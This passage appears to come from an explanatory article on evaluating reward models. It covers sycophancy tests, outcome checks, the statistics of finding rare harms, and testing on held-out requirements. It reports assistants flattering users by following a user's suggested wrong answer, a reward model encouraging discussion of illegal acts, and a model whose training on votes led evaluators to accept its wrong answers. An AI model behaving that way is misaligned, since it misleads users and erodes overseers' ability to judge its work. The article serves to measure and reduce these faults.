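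The team can use the same questions to test for sycophancy by changing the prompt and keeping the responses the same. Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants by adding sentences in which the user tentatively suggests an answer. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

To apply this to a reward model, the team would score the correct and incorrect answers under a neutral prompt, then again after the user suggests the incorrect one. For each prompt, it should subtract the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's, then compare these gaps rather than the raw scores, because the arbitrary constant in a score can change with the prompt. If the gap falls from 0.8 to −0.2, the user's suggestion has reversed the ranking.

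Later outcomes provide evidence that is unavailable to annotators and experts when they label a response. A team can check whether code still works after a month, or whether a user came back with the same problem. A week after users choose between two responses, it can also show a random sample of them the same pair again and ask which they would rather have received. If 30% of users reverse their choice on personal questions but only 5% do on factual ones, immediate labels deserve less trust on personal questions.

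Outcomes can also be misleading. They depend on luck and on what the user did next, and people who answer a follow-up survey may differ from those who don't. Some outcomes, such as how often a user returns, can improve because the user has become dependent on the assistant.

All of these tests check for faults the team has already thought of. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a way to find others. They save copies of a policy throughout training and have a language model describe how the policy's responses change. They keep the description that best explains the rewards, then repeat the search on the part of the rewards it leaves unexplained.

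The resulting list accounted for over 90% of the behaviour of several public reward models. In one case, it showed that a reward model made a policy more willing to discuss illegal acts. The method can't show whether an incentive is wrong, so people still have to read the list. Language models propose and check the descriptions, and they may overlook the same faults that the reward model does.

### Why a random test says little about rare harms

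Suppose the team has experts check 300 randomly chosen responses and they find no serious failures. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

For a large number of cases n, the bound is approximately 3/n, so a perfect result on 300 cases is consistent with a failure rate just under 1%. If the failure rate is much lower, a perfect result is likely even though the system sometimes fails.

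| True failure rate | Chance that 300 random cases contain no failure | Cases without failure needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 |

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the harm and on how many people use the system. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a failure affecting 1% of them would have reached 5 million people a week.

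The bound also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 70% of the model's wrong answers as correct after it was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. If the invented team's evaluators missed 70% of failures, finding none in 300 cases would only show that the failure rate is below about 3.3%.

The team can learn much more by choosing risky cases on purpose. Suppose 0.5% of its prompts ask about doses of medicine. A random sample of 300 prompts will contain one or two of these on average, and has a 22% chance of containing none. If the team instead draws all 300 prompts from the questions about doses and finds no failures, the failure rate for these questions is probably below 1%, so dangerous advice about doses would affect fewer than 1 in 20,000 prompts overall.

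The result applies only to the kind of prompt the team sampled. If the team finds these prompts by searching for drug names, it will miss users who describe a tablet by its colour. It also has to weight these cases by how common they are before including them in an overall failure rate.

### Testing on requirements held out of training

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing a single overall score with many separate requirements. The paper uses self-driving cars to show how a single score can hide a dangerous fault. A system trained to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting more accurately where people drive on wide, empty roads, while getting worse at avoiding hazards, because hazards are so rare that they have little effect on the average.

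In their framework, each requirement has its own measure of error, set of cases and maximum acceptable error. For the invented team, one requirement might be that the reward model ranks a dangerous dose above a safe one in at most 1% of pairs. Doing better than necessary on one requirement can't make up for failing another. The team trains on some requirements and holds back others for testing, as it did with the 500 comparisons. If the model also meets the requirements it was not trained on, it has probably learned something more general than how to meet the ones it was trained on.

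They also calculate how much testing this takes. Let γ be how far above its limit an error rate may be before it counts as a serious violation. To show with 95% confidence that at most a share ε of all requirements have serious violations, the model must pass

2 × log(20)/ε requirements, with log(2)/(2γ²) cases for each.

If ε is 1% and γ is 10 percentage points, this means 600 requirements with 35 cases each, or 21,000 cases. The number of requirements is twice the 300 in the earlier calculation because 35 cases guarantee only a 50% chance of exposing a serious violation. If ε is 5%, the totals fall to 120 requirements and 4,200 cases.

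These numbers don't suit rare, severe harms. With γ at 10 points, the requirement about doses would count as seriously violated only if the model were wrong in more than 11% of pairs. Reducing γ to 1 point raises the number of cases needed to 3,466 per requirement, or about 416,000 for 120 requirements. Even then, up to 5% of requirements could be seriously violated, possibly including the one about doses. A team that considers one requirement essential should test it separately with enough cases.

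The guarantee also covers only the population of requirements that the team draws its test from, and a large collection of near-duplicates can leave important aims untested. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent write the requirements, but warn that the agent and the model could have the same blind spots. The model must also stay fixed during testing, so a team that changes the model after a failure needs new requirements for the next test.

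The proof does not show how many training requirements a model needs before it will also meet new ones. It also assumes that each error measurement is correct, so if annotators misjudge which of two doses is dangerous, the model can pass the requirement by making the same mistake.
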